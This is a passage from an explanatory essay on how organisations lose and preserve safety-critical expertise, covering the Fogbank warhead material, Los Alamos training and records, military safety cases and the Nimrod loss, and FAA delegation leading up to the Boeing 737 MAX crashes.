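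According to MacKenzie's interviews, weapon designers and factories once consulted each other often. Manufacturing inevitably left small nicks and scratches on some parts, and testing or discarding every damaged part would have cost too much. Factories instead sent reports to the laboratories, where designers decided whether each flaw mattered. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore were handling 150 to 200 such requests a month for each type of weapon. The purpose was to decide what to do with damaged parts, but the exchange presumably also taught factory staff what designers worried about, and taught designers how factories really worked. This learning ends when production stops, although nobody had listed it as training.

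The two accounts imply different remedies. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right that the designers' judgement is what is scarce, a laboratory should make sure that each designer trains a successor. If Sims is right, a laboratory with excellent designers and engineers could still do badly because they have never finished a project together, and training each group separately would not help with that.

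### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried by American submarines. The government has never disclosed what Fogbank is, but the story of its production is public. Most of it is in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress.

A plant in Tennessee made Fogbank, a material used in the W76 nuclear warhead, in the 1980s. Production ended, and in the 1990s the plant's owners dismantled the facilities except for a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the federal agency in charge of the weapons laboratories and factories, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed Fogbank again. It had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew how to run it had retired or left.

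NNSA listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks and sensibly planned to build a new facility early enough to allow two years of relearning, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute material. It carried out little of this plan properly. The new facility opened about a year late. The pilot plant ran from 2000 until 2003, when managers moved its money to other weapons, and it got new funding only in 2004. NNSA dropped the substitute partly because the Navy preferred a material with a test record, and partly because NNSA had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

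In March 2007 NNSA discovered that the final batches had problems. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to keep the project on schedule, and NNSA completed the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby, which included keeping its technicians in practice so that their skills would not fade too.

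Los Alamos published its own account, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", later in 2009. The new process cleaned one of the starting materials differently from the old one, which removed an impurity that the finished product needed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so this was unrecognised knowledge in Collins's sense.

### Lost expertise or bad management?

In a set of questions and answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe for FOGBANK. The agency said it had closed a factory and then had to create a new one, which is always hard with a complex material. It conceded that retirements had "further complicated" the job.

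Critics outside the agency blamed its managers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009) used GAO's evidence to argue that poor planning and managerial incompetence had done at least as much harm as the lack of a trained workforce. Nukewatch thought the restart had needed only some emphasis on production. Supporters of a new warhead had cited Fogbank as proof that the country could not maintain its old ones. This gave disarmament groups a reason to play down the loss of knowledge and NNSA a reason to sound reassuring.

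The management reading explains the delay well. GAO pointed out that the new facility opened a year late and the first warhead was also a year late. The programme manager had no authority over the building work, and NNSA and its contractor argued about which safety rules applied. When the pilot plant got money again, its staff learned that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the product. More time in the pilot plant might well have exposed the problem before it delayed a warhead.

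Bad management explains less well why anybody needed two years of relearning. A competent manager would have protected those two years, but they were needed because records and people were missing. The relearning led to a year's delay because it was badly managed. I put more weight on the management failures than the popular version of the story does, since NNSA had correctly identified the risk seven years before the bad batches.

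NNSA's denial and GAO's finding can also both be true. The agency may well have had the recipe, meaning every instruction that anybody thought worth writing down. But the recipe was incomplete in a way its writers could not have known, and it had worked for years because the old starting material made up for the gap. NNSA was confident that it could repeat an earlier success, but it misjudged what it still knew how to do. In its review of an earlier refurbishment, the agency had itself warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" was often wrong.

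### The conditions of loss

The laboratories' experience suggests four conditions under which an organisation loses expertise. They often occur together, but they need different remedies.

- People stop practising. Skills weaken even in those who stay, and newcomers never get the experience at all. GAO had already found this in the first warhead refurbishment, of the W87, where restarting "an atrophied production complex" helped to put the work behind schedule. Small-scale practice can slow the decline, but it has to survive budget cuts, which the Fogbank pilot plant did not.
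- Many experts leave at about the same time. A steady trickle of retirements lets each person train a successor on live work. If production has stopped, however, there is no live work, and staff who joined together in a period of growth will tend to retire together as well. An organisation can see this coming from its employees' ages.
- Success depends on something nobody has noticed. Exit interviews cannot recover it, because the expert does not know it either. An organisation has a better chance if it keeps samples of the old product and materials for comparison, and runs the old and new processes side by side before closing the old one.
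- Groups that need one another stop working together. During the refurbishment of the B61 bomb, NNSA tested to a requirement from the 1960s that the armed forces no longer needed. The military command responsible took two years to say so and another two to change the requirement, and meanwhile NNSA spent $11 million trying to develop a new material. GAO called this a failure of oversight. It also looks like two organisations that had forgotten which questions to ask each other.

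The third condition is the most troublesome for safety engineering because it comes without warning. A team cannot track variables it has never noticed the way it tracks retirements and idle months. It can only treat any change of supplier, tool or procedure as something that could change the result, even when the written specification stays the same.

### How Los Alamos trains and records now

In the spring issue of its magazine, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) described a large effort to preserve its staff's knowledge. Leslie Sherrill, a physicist there, said that people in weapons design physics take 5 to 10 years to become truly productive. Designers gave MacKenzie and Spinardi a similar estimate for training more than thirty years earlier, when computers were far less powerful. The comparison is loose, since "productive" and "trained" may mean different things, but it gives no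 sign that better tools have shortened the apprenticeship.

The laboratory's most intensive course is the Theoretical Institute for Thermonuclear and Nuclear Studies, known as TITANS. It takes 10 to 15 people at a time from the design and computational physics divisions, who spend up to 20 hours a week on it for three years. Teachers have begun moving homework and some lessons online, and plan to record lectures. Since 2019, 4,000 employees have also taken a short introductory course on weapons and the organisations that make them. This course should give people from different specialties some common vocabulary, but it is far from equivalent to working on a project together.

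A separate team has made more than 100 video recordings of experts over eight years, many of them with people close to retirement. Ron Cosimi, a retired physicist who directed nuclear tests, said that in his day knowledge "went from one brain to another, and now a lot of it is gone". He said the people running tests were too busy to write things down. He wants scientists to record why they do something as well as how. A successor needs those reasons when circumstances change and the old procedure no longer fits.

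The laboratory also has an AI search tool, Terrier, which covers more than two million classified documents. Its developers began by interviewing weapons experts and mapping the important concepts and how they connect. They estimated that cataloguing eight decades of paper by hand would take one person about 2,000 years, so software reads the scanned pages, and language models summarise them and pick out keywords for experts to review. A user types a question and gets results from the relevant documents rather than a general answer written by the AI.

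Terrier addresses a real problem, since most of the people who wrote those documents are gone and nobody else knows where to look. Good records can be valuable long after a factory closes. Los Alamos still uses those from Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that documented its processes in detail, whereas the process for making Fogbank was poorly documented. A search might even reveal a variable that nobody thought important, if a clerk happened to note a change of supplier. But it cannot find what nobody wrote down, and readers still have to judge how far to trust an old test report.

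Practice is harder to supply than documents. Los Alamos is now designing the W93, the first new American warhead in nearly 30 years, which gives its younger staff a complete project that requires designers and engineers to work together. They are also recording their decisions for their successors. The laboratory estimates that a package of selected reading saves each new member of the W93 team 55 hours of searching. It gives no figure for improvement in judgement, which is much harder to measure without full tests. It could partly measure this by giving trainees the file on an old test, with the result removed, and asking them to predict the result and say which parts of the simulation they distrust.

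The laboratory's programmes mostly serve its own employees, and the federal officials who oversee the laboratories are a separate workforce. NNSA has its largest workload since the Cold War, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (October 2026). Newhouse (2026) reported in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* that the agency has meanwhile lost more staff than it gained in its recent hiring and has cut back some oversight. An archive at Los Alamos will not replace the departed officials' experience of questioning the laboratories' work.

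## What safety documents preserve and what they leave out

Fogbank's makers kept few records, but an organisation that keeps extensive records can also lose judgement. In nuclear power, rail and military aviation, engineers must explain in writing why they believe a system is acceptably safe. These documents preserve conclusions and evidence well, but are much worse at preserving doubts and discarded options. A long document can also hide that nobody looked hard for danger.

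### From hazard log to safety case

The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from Britain's military aviation regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, includes a worked example about whether aircrew are competent for their tasks. A simplified version, in which the task is mid-air refuelling, shows how engineers turn a worry into a formal argument.

Safety documentation starts with a hazard log, a running list of hazards, the measures against them and who has to act. One entry might be "crew refuels in mid-air without recent practice". The causes could include too few training flights or an out-of-date training record, and the possible harm is a collision. The entry stays open until somebody has dealt with the hazard.

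Engineers then assess the risk, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. They first try to eliminate a hazard, and if they can't, they reduce its probability or severity. The squadron could eliminate this hazard by never refuelling in the air, but then it could not fly long patrols. It therefore requires a minimum amount of recent practice, and a supervisor checks each crew's record before the flight.

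Some risk remains, because a well-practised crew can still make a mistake. In British military aviation, a named duty holder, usually a senior officer, decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable". The second condition means reducing the risk further would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth.

Engineers then build the safety case from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The manual cites Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, who argued that even a large amount of evidence is unexplained without an argument. Kelly also held that nobody can argue that a system is safe without saying how and where people will use it. His example was a house brick, which is dangerous in some uses (Kelly, 2003).

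Large arguments are hard to follow in prose, so many engineers draw them in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at York developed in the 1990s. The researchers first tried to apply the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument directly. But engineers in industry needed to present their reasoning at several levels of detail, according to REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, an account of the work for a national assessment of British university research. The York group therefore added ideas from software engineering, where designers break large goals into smaller ones. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case that used GSN.

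The table sets out part of the refuelling argument in GSN.

| GSN element | Usual shape | In the refuelling example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | Aircrew are in current practice for mid-air refuelling |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | This type of aircraft, by day and night, with the minimum practice given in the flying orders |
| Strategy (how the argument divides the claim) | Parallelogram | Argue separately about checks on crews and about opportunities to practise |
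| Sub-goals | Rectangles | Supervisors check every crew's practice before flight; the squadron has enough aircraft and flying hours for everyone to practise |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | The engineers have identified all credible hazards |
| Solutions (evidence) | Circles | Crew logbooks, records of monthly logbook checks, records of aircraft availability |

A reader of the diagram starts at the top goal and follows the lines down to the evidence. Logbooks alone prove little because they are only reliable if crews keep them up to date, so the argument also needs evidence that supervisors check them every month. If the checks stop, anyone can trace which claims have lost their support, which is an advantage over a folder of certificates.

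### What the diagram leaves out

Suppose the flying orders require three refuellings in the past 90 days. Whoever chose that number may have considered five and decided that the squadron could not spare the fuel, or considered putting an instructor on every difficult flight. GSN has a symbol for justifying a choice, so an engineer can record why three seemed enough, but it has no prompt for listing the rejected options. A later commander with a good simulator would want to know whether three was the safest number or just the most the squadron had fuel for.

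Doubts tend to disappear too. An instructor might think that three refuellings are too few for night flying, but the claim in the rectangle is still a flat statement that crews are in practice. Kelly warned about claims such as "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated", which refer the reader to the hazard log when the real position is less tidy. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) recommend recording each doubt that could defeat the argument (a "defeater") and how the engineers resolved it, so that successors don't repeat the work and reviewers have somewhere to start. They also recommend recording the doubts that nobody could resolve.

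Safety documents also leave out how hard the evidence was to get. A circle labelled "logbook checks" looks the same whether the first check found no errors or staff spent months correcting wrong entries. An engineer who remembers those months will suspect the records sooner than a newcomer will. A one-line note recording, for example, how many checks failed before the first clean one would preserve some of that suspicion.

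Most of these omissions are relational knowledge in Collins's scheme, because the engineers could write them down if somebody asked. Even then, some of what the instructor knows would still be missing. An instructor watching a crew approach the tanker might sense that they are less sure of themselves than their logbook suggests, but have no way to record that in a circle.

### The Nimrod safety case

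On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) had accepted a safety case for the Nimrod fleet only the year before. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry into the loss, and his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), made the safety case notorious.

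The Nimrod was lost after fuel reached a very hot air duct. Haddon-Cave (2017) called the loss "a pure technical failure" in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The Military Aviation Authority summarises his inquiry's findings differently, saying it was at least as likely as not that no part had failed. The fuel most probably overflowed through a valve, ran back along the fuselage and seeped in near the duct, while both the valve and the duct were working as designed. Engineers who looked only for parts that might break would have missed this hazard, because it came from where the parts were placed.

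The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, compiled the safety case for the MOD. Several statements in it about fire were wrong, and the last column of the table suggests who could have corrected them.

| In the safety case | On the aircraft | Likely source of a correction |
|---|---|---|
| A system to detect and suppress fire protected the area | The area had neither | Anyone who inspected it |
| The hot duct was in use only during engine start | It was routinely in use throughout flight, to supply extra air conditioning | Aircrew |
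| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places, and did not cover some parts at all | Maintenance staff |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 | Maintenance staff, or the leak records |

The authors also missed the danger from the overflow valve, although fuel had come out of it and re-entered the fuselage on earlier flights.

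Little of this knowledge was hard to put into words. Crews could have said in one sentence that the duct was in use throughout the flight. But Haddon-Cave found that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, had helped prepare the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. Anyone who wanted to read all of it had to use a single computer terminal at a BAE Systems site.

The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry's report, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open and over 30% unclassified, and the MOD signed off the case during a PowerPoint presentation. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, explained this by saying that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. They thought they were documenting what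 they already knew, so they had little reason to investigate.

He called the result "paper safety", by which he meant safety documentation that confirms a conclusion already reached and does not reduce risk. He thought such documents had become dangerous because they gave people a false sense of security. For example, a reader who believed the area had a fire suppression system would have had less reason to keep thinking about fire there.

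The MOD received a written warning eight years before the accident. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the inquiry's report, describes a 1998 review of the Nimrod fleet that warned of low staffing, declining experience and the strain of keeping old aircraft flying. Notes of a meeting about the review dismissed these concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". As with Boisjoly's warning about the cold, people voiced their judgement, but it had no effect because the listeners wanted data.

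The safety case was only partly to blame. Between 2000 and 2006 the MOD's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20%, and the wider ministry abolished the post of RAF chief engineer, scaled back its airworthiness audits and let aircraft engineering skills decline. Even a well-written safety case might have had little effect in those conditions. But the regulations had given the MOD an occasion to re-examine an old design, and Haddon-Cave considered this the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

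He recommended keeping safety cases but making them short, preparing them inside the armed forces, and giving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major part in the work. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that authors would start from what could go wrong, but the MOD kept the old name. The Military Aviation Authority did accept his recommendation to involve users, and it refuses to supply a template that staff could fill in without much thought.

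### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem extends beyond one bad example. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) treats a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. Her main worry is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, because people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for signs that it is. She has also criticised assurance that begins only after the design is finished, when a serious problem is hard to admit.

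The bias could also affect the regulator. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, the safety researcher Andrew Rae reported Leveson's suggestion that reviewers slip into the mindset of the people presenting the evidence. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, replied by asking why the engineers who check compliance for civil aviation regulators did not suffer badly from the same bias. His question is a fair challenge to the idea that safety cases are uniquely prone to the bias, but it gives no reason to think they are free of it.

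Kelly had described many of the same faults in a 2008 article, "Are Safety Cases Working?", before the Nimrod inquiry reported. One was the "apologetic" safety case, in which engineers start too late to change the design and so make the best excuse the evidence allows. Another was the belief that the aim is to produce a document. Although he had helped develop GSN, he also warned that elaborate coloured diagrams make writers and readers overconfident. He thought competent engineers could avoid these traps, and he stressed that a safety case needs a skilled critic as well as a skilled writer.

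Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea oil and gas for ten years and helped develop the safety case rules there, replied to Leveson in 2011 in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He agreed that confirmation bias matters and said the remedy is rigorous challenge by a regulator. He objected to her unsourced statement that industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". But the British figures he pointed to begin in the late 1990s, several years after the rules came in, so they can't show whether the rules helped. Major accidents are also too rare for such comparisons to show much.

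Wilkinson's better evidence is a 2003 review of the British offshore rules by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the view that safety cases improve how companies identify and control hazards. For some companies, preparing a safety case was the first time they had thought about their operations in such a structured way. But Vectra reviewed perceived benefits, and people who have spent years on a safety case may be inclined to think it was worthwhile.

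Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), York researchers who work on safety cases, write in *Safety Cases* that the evidence for the method's value is poor. They reject the claim that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism. They also point out that hardly any safety method has good evidence behind it, so they think researchers should ask whether safety cases work better than alternatives such as detailed rules for each industry.

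The Nimrod safety case was badly made, as defenders of safety cases usually reply. But this defence has the same weakness as blaming every failed replication on a lack of skill. If advocates decide that a safety case was bad only after an accident, no accident can count against the method. They would need to say in advance what makes a safety case good, then check whether reviewers can tell good ones from bad ones.

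Another possibility, raised by Habli and colleagues, is that safety cases work by making engineers understand their own system better. If so, the people who build the argument get most of the benefit, and an organisation that outsources or automates the writing gets the document without the understanding. This would fit Nimrod well. It would also mean that a successor who inherits an excellent safety case may need to rebuild parts of it to learn what its writers knew.

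### Safety work and lessons nobody looks up

In *Safety Work versus the Safety of Work* (2019), Rae and his colleague David Provan distinguish two things that organisations often confuse. Safety work is what people do in the name of safety, such as holding audits and writing safety cases. The safety of work is how well the people doing a job, and those around them, avoid harm. Safety work can satisfy managers, customers and regulators for years without making the job any safer.

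One way to apply this distinction to a document is to ask what changed because of it. The Nimrod safety case led nobody to move the valve, insulate the duct properly or stop using the duct in flight. A safety case that changes nothing can still be useful, since a serious search for hazards may find that the design was already good. But the organisation should then be able to say what its engineers looked for and what they would have done if they had found it.

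NASA has kept a database of lessons from past projects since the 1990s and instructs its managers to use it. The GAO surveyed those managers and reported in 2002 that they did not routinely share lessons across the agency. It recommended supplementing the database with mentoring and storytelling. Ten years later, NASA's inspector general found that programme and project managers still rarely consulted the database or contributed to it. The two reviews show that instructing managers to consult a database has little effect by itself. They measured use rather than accidents, so they do not show that using the database more would have made missions safer.

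Argument patterns are reusable outlines of safety arguments that worked before. According to Habli and colleagues, engineers have reported very little reuse of them, particularly between organisations, mainly because few people publish their experience.

Lessons also fail to pass from one industry to another. After a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999, Lord Cullen's public inquiry heard that railway safety cases were bureaucratic, that companies relied too much on outside consultants, and that auditors checked paperwork instead of what happened in practice. Work on the Nimrod safety case began in April 2001, the year Cullen began publishing his findings, and the safety case had all the same faults. Anyone at the MOD could have read his report, but the people preparing an aircraft safety case had no particular reason to read about a railway accident.

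Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, has since tried a more promising method. Its guide to safety cases has an appendix on the shortcomings and traps that the Nimrod inquiry described, so inspectors who open the guide for an ordinary assessment come across these lessons without searching for them. Nobody seems to have tested whether this changes what inspectors notice.

### What makes a record usable later

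The evidence on this question comes mostly from accident inquiries and official guidance rather than experiments. It supports four features, some of which are easier to provide than others.

Reasons are probably the most valuable addition, because circumstances change and a successor who has only the result cannot judge how far it still applies. The Military Aviation Authority suggests starting the safety case early enough to record why designers chose some features and rejected others. In the refuelling example, if a note recorded that the squadron chose three practices because fuel was short, a later commander would know to revisit the number when fuel is plentiful. Recording reasons makes documents longer, though, and Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases were already so long that readers could not find the main dangers. Engineers therefore have to choose which decisions to explain,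 and a decision that people argued about is a good candidate.

Near-misses belong in the file as well, but recording each one separately isn't enough. The Nimrod's maintainers dealt with fuel leaks for decades, and the inquiry found that nobody was monitoring the trend. Someone has to compare the incidents with the probabilities in the safety case. A leak every fortnight should have led an engineer to reject the figure of one in a million flying hours.

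Records are more useful when readers know whom to ask about them. The Military Aviation Authority wants each piece of evidence to have an owner who understands which claim depends on it and has the authority to report weaknesses. The current owner may not know why a predecessor made a particular choice, so it would help to name the original author too, for as long as that person can be reached and is willing to help. Many authors in the cancer replications were unwilling.

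Kelly called a safety case that nobody opens again "shelf-ware". *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* attributes the lack of regular revision partly to arguments that have grown so large that engineers struggle to work out how a change to the system affects them. A diagram helps because it links each claim to its evidence.

Revising a safety case can also keep people in practice at arguing about safety. In the same mailing-list discussion, an engineer described a three-year railway project with 50 people. Staff came and went, and the safety case helped the team track the progress of its safety work. Those who stayed had to keep returning to the document, so newcomers could ask them about it while the work was still under way. A team that revises its safety case only when a regulator asks will have fewer such conversations, and by then the people who remember the original doubts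 may have left.

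## How regulators rely on the judgement of the engineers they regulate

The official who reads a safety case usually knows less about the system than the engineers who wrote the case. In American civil aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore lets the manufacturer's engineers do most of the checking on its behalf. The sociologist John Downer argued that the FAA has little choice, because judging a new aircraft takes tacit knowledge that only people who build aircraft have. The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, raise doubts about this arrangement. In British fire safety, by contrast, officials relied on engineers who had not been licensed by anyone.

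### Firing birds into an engine

Before the FAA approves a new jet engine, the manufacturer must show that the engine can withstand bird strikes. Testers run the engine at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. Downer (2009) chose this test in *Watching the Watchmaker* because it looks simple but still leaves a great deal to the judgement of the people who apply the rule.

Engines are expensive to destroy, so each test has to represent the worst likely bird strike. The FAA therefore requires the bird to hit the engine where it is most vulnerable. In most modern engines this critical point is the front edge of a fan blade, but it depends on the design. A heavier or faster bird changes the size of the slice each blade cuts from it, which can move the greatest stress to the root of the blade. A wide blade may twist far enough to hit its neighbour. The FAA's 2001 guidance on finding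 the critical point consists of examples like these, so an engineer still has to decide which one fits the engine being tested.

People also disagree about the speed. The test uses birds travelling at 200 knots, roughly the speed of an airliner at takeoff and landing. Critics wanted 250 knots, the fastest that aircraft may normally fly below 10,000 feet. The FAA replied that a faster bird would make the test easier, because 200 knots is more likely to make the blade cut the heaviest slice of bird at the worst angle. The Air Line Pilots Association doubted that anyone had proved this. The right speed depends on how a particular blade bends and cracks, which specialists also dispute.

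The FAA could write another rule for finding the most vulnerable point, but somebody would then have to judge whether that rule suited a blade of a new shape. Rules narrow the argument and let engineers compare one engine with another, but applying them still takes judgement. This is also only one test of one of the aircraft's many systems.

### Engineers with two masters

In 1980 Boeing expected about 4,000 engineers to be working on its new 767 at the busiest stage. The FAA team for a new airliner had 20 to 30 professionals, most of whom also had other duties. Lockheed estimated that certifying a large airliner meant submitting some 300,000 drawings and changes and 2,000 engineering reports. These figures come from the National Academies' *Improving Aircraft Safety*, a review that the government commissioned after a crash killed 273 people in 1979.

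The FAA manages this volume through designees. A designee is an engineer, usually employed by the manufacturer, whom a regulator authorises to check compliance on its behalf. Designees typically have 15 to 20 years' experience and work on the aircraft they assess, and the manufacturer pays them. Congress first allowed the practice in the 1920s. In 1980 the FAA still kept some work for its own staff, including decisions on which regulations applied and whether to approve each proposed test, and all analyses of what would happen if something failed.

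It did not keep them for long. In *Aircraft Certification* (1993), Kenneth Mead, a GAO official, gave Congress the following figures for new airliner designs.

| | 1980 | 1992 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designees | 299 | 1,287 | 330% |
| FAA engineers and test pilots | 89 | 117 | 31% |
| Designees for each FAA employee | About 3 | 11 | |

The Boeing 747-400, which the FAA certified in 1989, had a complex computer system for managing the flight. FAA engineers did not understand it well enough to contribute to the test requirements, so they let Boeing's designees approve all of it. According to Downer, the FAA branches that handled advanced computer systems delegated an estimated 75 to 95% of test plans, while branches that handled familiar areas such as aircraft structures delegated less. The FAA therefore delegated most where the technology was newest, although it had said that delegation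 would free its staff to concentrate on the critical areas.

FAA staff were also becoming less experienced. In the Seattle branch responsible for electrical, mechanical and software systems, the share of engineers with at least six years of certification experience fell from 58% in 1987 to about 17% in 1993. Engineers who wanted promotion had to leave the unit. Boeing officials told the GAO that they had to educate a new set of FAA staff on every project. Only one of the 12 engineers who approved software in Seattle and Los Angeles had taken a software course in the previous three fiscal years.

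Delegation probably made this worse. An engineer who no longer reviews braking systems stops learning about them, much as weapons designers lost practice when testing stopped. An internal FAA review warned in 1989 that any further delegation would leave the agency less able to understand what designees were doing, but the number of designees kept rising. According to the follow-up notes to GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (1993), the FAA issued guidance in 1995 and 1996 on which tasks its own staff must perform and how they should evaluate designees.

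### Judging people in place of machines

Downer argues that if FAA staff can't judge a flight computer, they can still judge the engineers. He starts from a point widely accepted in aviation, that an aircraft could meet every standard, pass every test and still be unsafe. Approval therefore depends on informal judgement, and the people best able to exercise it work for the manufacturer, so the public has no particular reason to trust them. The FAA is independent but lacks their knowledge. It can, however, find out which engineers are competent and honest, and vouch for them.

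Relying on engineers' judgement takes interactional expertise. FAA staff could not design a wing, but they talk with people who do, and learn who is careful, who cuts corners and which design is making colleagues uneasy. One engineer told Downer that peers are the best judges of who understands a technology and who can only "talk a good game". Regulators elsewhere work in a similar way. In an interview that MacKenzie supplied, a British defence official said that firms had some pockets "you wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine" and other pockets that were perfectly good for safety-critical work. An oil-industry regulator asked contractors not to change key staff without consulting him first.

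In one example from Mead's testimony, an FAA specialist heard informally from such a contact in the industry that Boeing's proposed design for the 777 left out "crack stoppers", devices that keep cracks in the fuselage skin from growing to a dangerous size. He intervened, and said that Boeing was reviewing its testing procedures as a result. The FAA engineer responsible had not consulted him, because she believed there was no problem, and no procedure required her to.

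Downer's evidence, mostly interviews and official reviews, supports the claim that the FAA relies on judging people, but doesn't show that it judges them well. American airliners had a good safety record, and of the 122 accidents between 1983 and 1992 that wrecked an airliner and had a known cause, only 16 resulted from a failure of design, systems or structure. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) instead attributes this record to the industry changing its designs slowly and learning from large fleets of nearly identical aircraft in service. Testing can't prove that a part will fail less than once in a billion hours, since a single test would have to run for more than 114,000 years. Nuclear reactors are too few and too varied for regulators to learn from them as the aviation industry learns from its fleets, so nuclear regulators can't expect the same success from similar procedures.

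The two papers are consistent, but together they are less reassuring than either is alone. A regulator can trust engineers' judgement partly because experience in service keeps correcting it. That correction has not yet happened for a new feature, which is also the kind of feature the regulator is least able to check directly.

### The conflict of interest

A designee answers to the FAA but is paid by the manufacturer. The National Academies' committee thought this conflict of interest was kept in check because engineers care about their professional reputation, manufacturers need safe aircraft, and the FAA supervises designees and reserves the most critical decisions for itself. It called the system "not only appropriate but indispensable". The last safeguard was already weakening when the committee wrote, and had largely disappeared from some projects by the end of the decade.

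Aircraft manufacturers have a commercial interest in safety. After a series of accidents to the DC-10 in the 1970s and 1980s, one airline ran full-page advertisements saying that it owned none. Sales of the DC-10 and its successor suffered, and McDonnell Douglas eventually had to merge with Boeing. But a manufacturer's survival may also depend on getting a new aircraft to market, and Downer found it hard to believe that this pressure never affects how much risk the manufacturer accepts. He added that an engineer who helped build a system is unlikely to be its most impartial judge.

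A regulator that asks respected insiders whom to trust will also tend to absorb their idea of what safety means, which is a problem even if every designee is scrupulous. Aviation engineers and regulators mostly define a safe aircraft as one that does not crash. This makes it harder for the FAA to argue for measures that would help people survive a crash, such as the smoke hoods and backward-facing seats that some campaigners want.

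### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was the latest version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS acted on readings from a single sensor. It contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed all 346 people on board.

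In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the design, it had delegated 79 of 91. These numbers come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The delegated work included MCAS. According to Mike Dostert, an FAA engineer who wrote a critical white paper after the crashes, an FAA manager told investigators that the reasons were limited resources and a tight schedule.

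During development, Boeing quadrupled how far MCAS could move the aircraft's controls. Dostert says in *Aircraft Certification Service Considerations for Addressing Shortfalls* that those rushing the certification did not tell FAA engineers about the change. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process.

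As with the Nimrod's hot duct, a single sentence could have told the FAA about the change to MCAS. But it took judgement to see that the change mattered enough to reopen the safety assessment, and FAA engineers who were not following the design had nothing to prompt them to ask. Some of Boeing's own representatives raised safety concerns about the MAX inside the company, but the House committee found that they didn't pass these on to the FAA because nothing required them to.

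The share of work the FAA delegated can't fully explain the MAX crashes. Mead cited an internal FAA study that put delegation on the 747-400 at 95% of certification activities. The figure for the MAX was lower, at about 87% of the listed tasks, yet the 747-400 had no comparable disaster. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have counted differently.

The FAA changed how its designees were chosen. Under the older system, as Dostert describes it, Boeing proposed a candidate and FAA engineers watched that person work as a trainee. They assessed the candidate's grasp of the regulations, technical competence and ethics, then granted as much authority as they thought the person deserved. Designees could talk directly to the FAA engineers who had approved them. In 2005 the FAA established a programme, fully introduced over the next four years, that gave authority to the company as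 an organisation. Boeing now selected its own representatives and judged their competence, and Dostert says that they needed permission to contact the FAA.

If Downer is right, this was a serious mistake, because the FAA had already lost much of its ability to judge the machines and was now giving up much of its ability to judge the people. In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of the company's representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure". FAA engineers in regular contact with them might have heard about the pressure earlier.

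Dostert's account is partisan, since he wants the old system back, and his claim that the FAA "retained oversight" of the 747-400 is hard to reconcile with the GAO's evidence. The old system had failures too. A Boeing 767 crashed in Thailand in 1991 after an engine's thrust reverser, which slows an aircraft on landing, deployed in flight. All 223 people on board died. Investigators found that nobody had tested, in flight or in a wind tunnel, what would happen if the reverser deployed at high speed. The American representative on the investigation thought the FAA had added little value when it certified that design in 1982.

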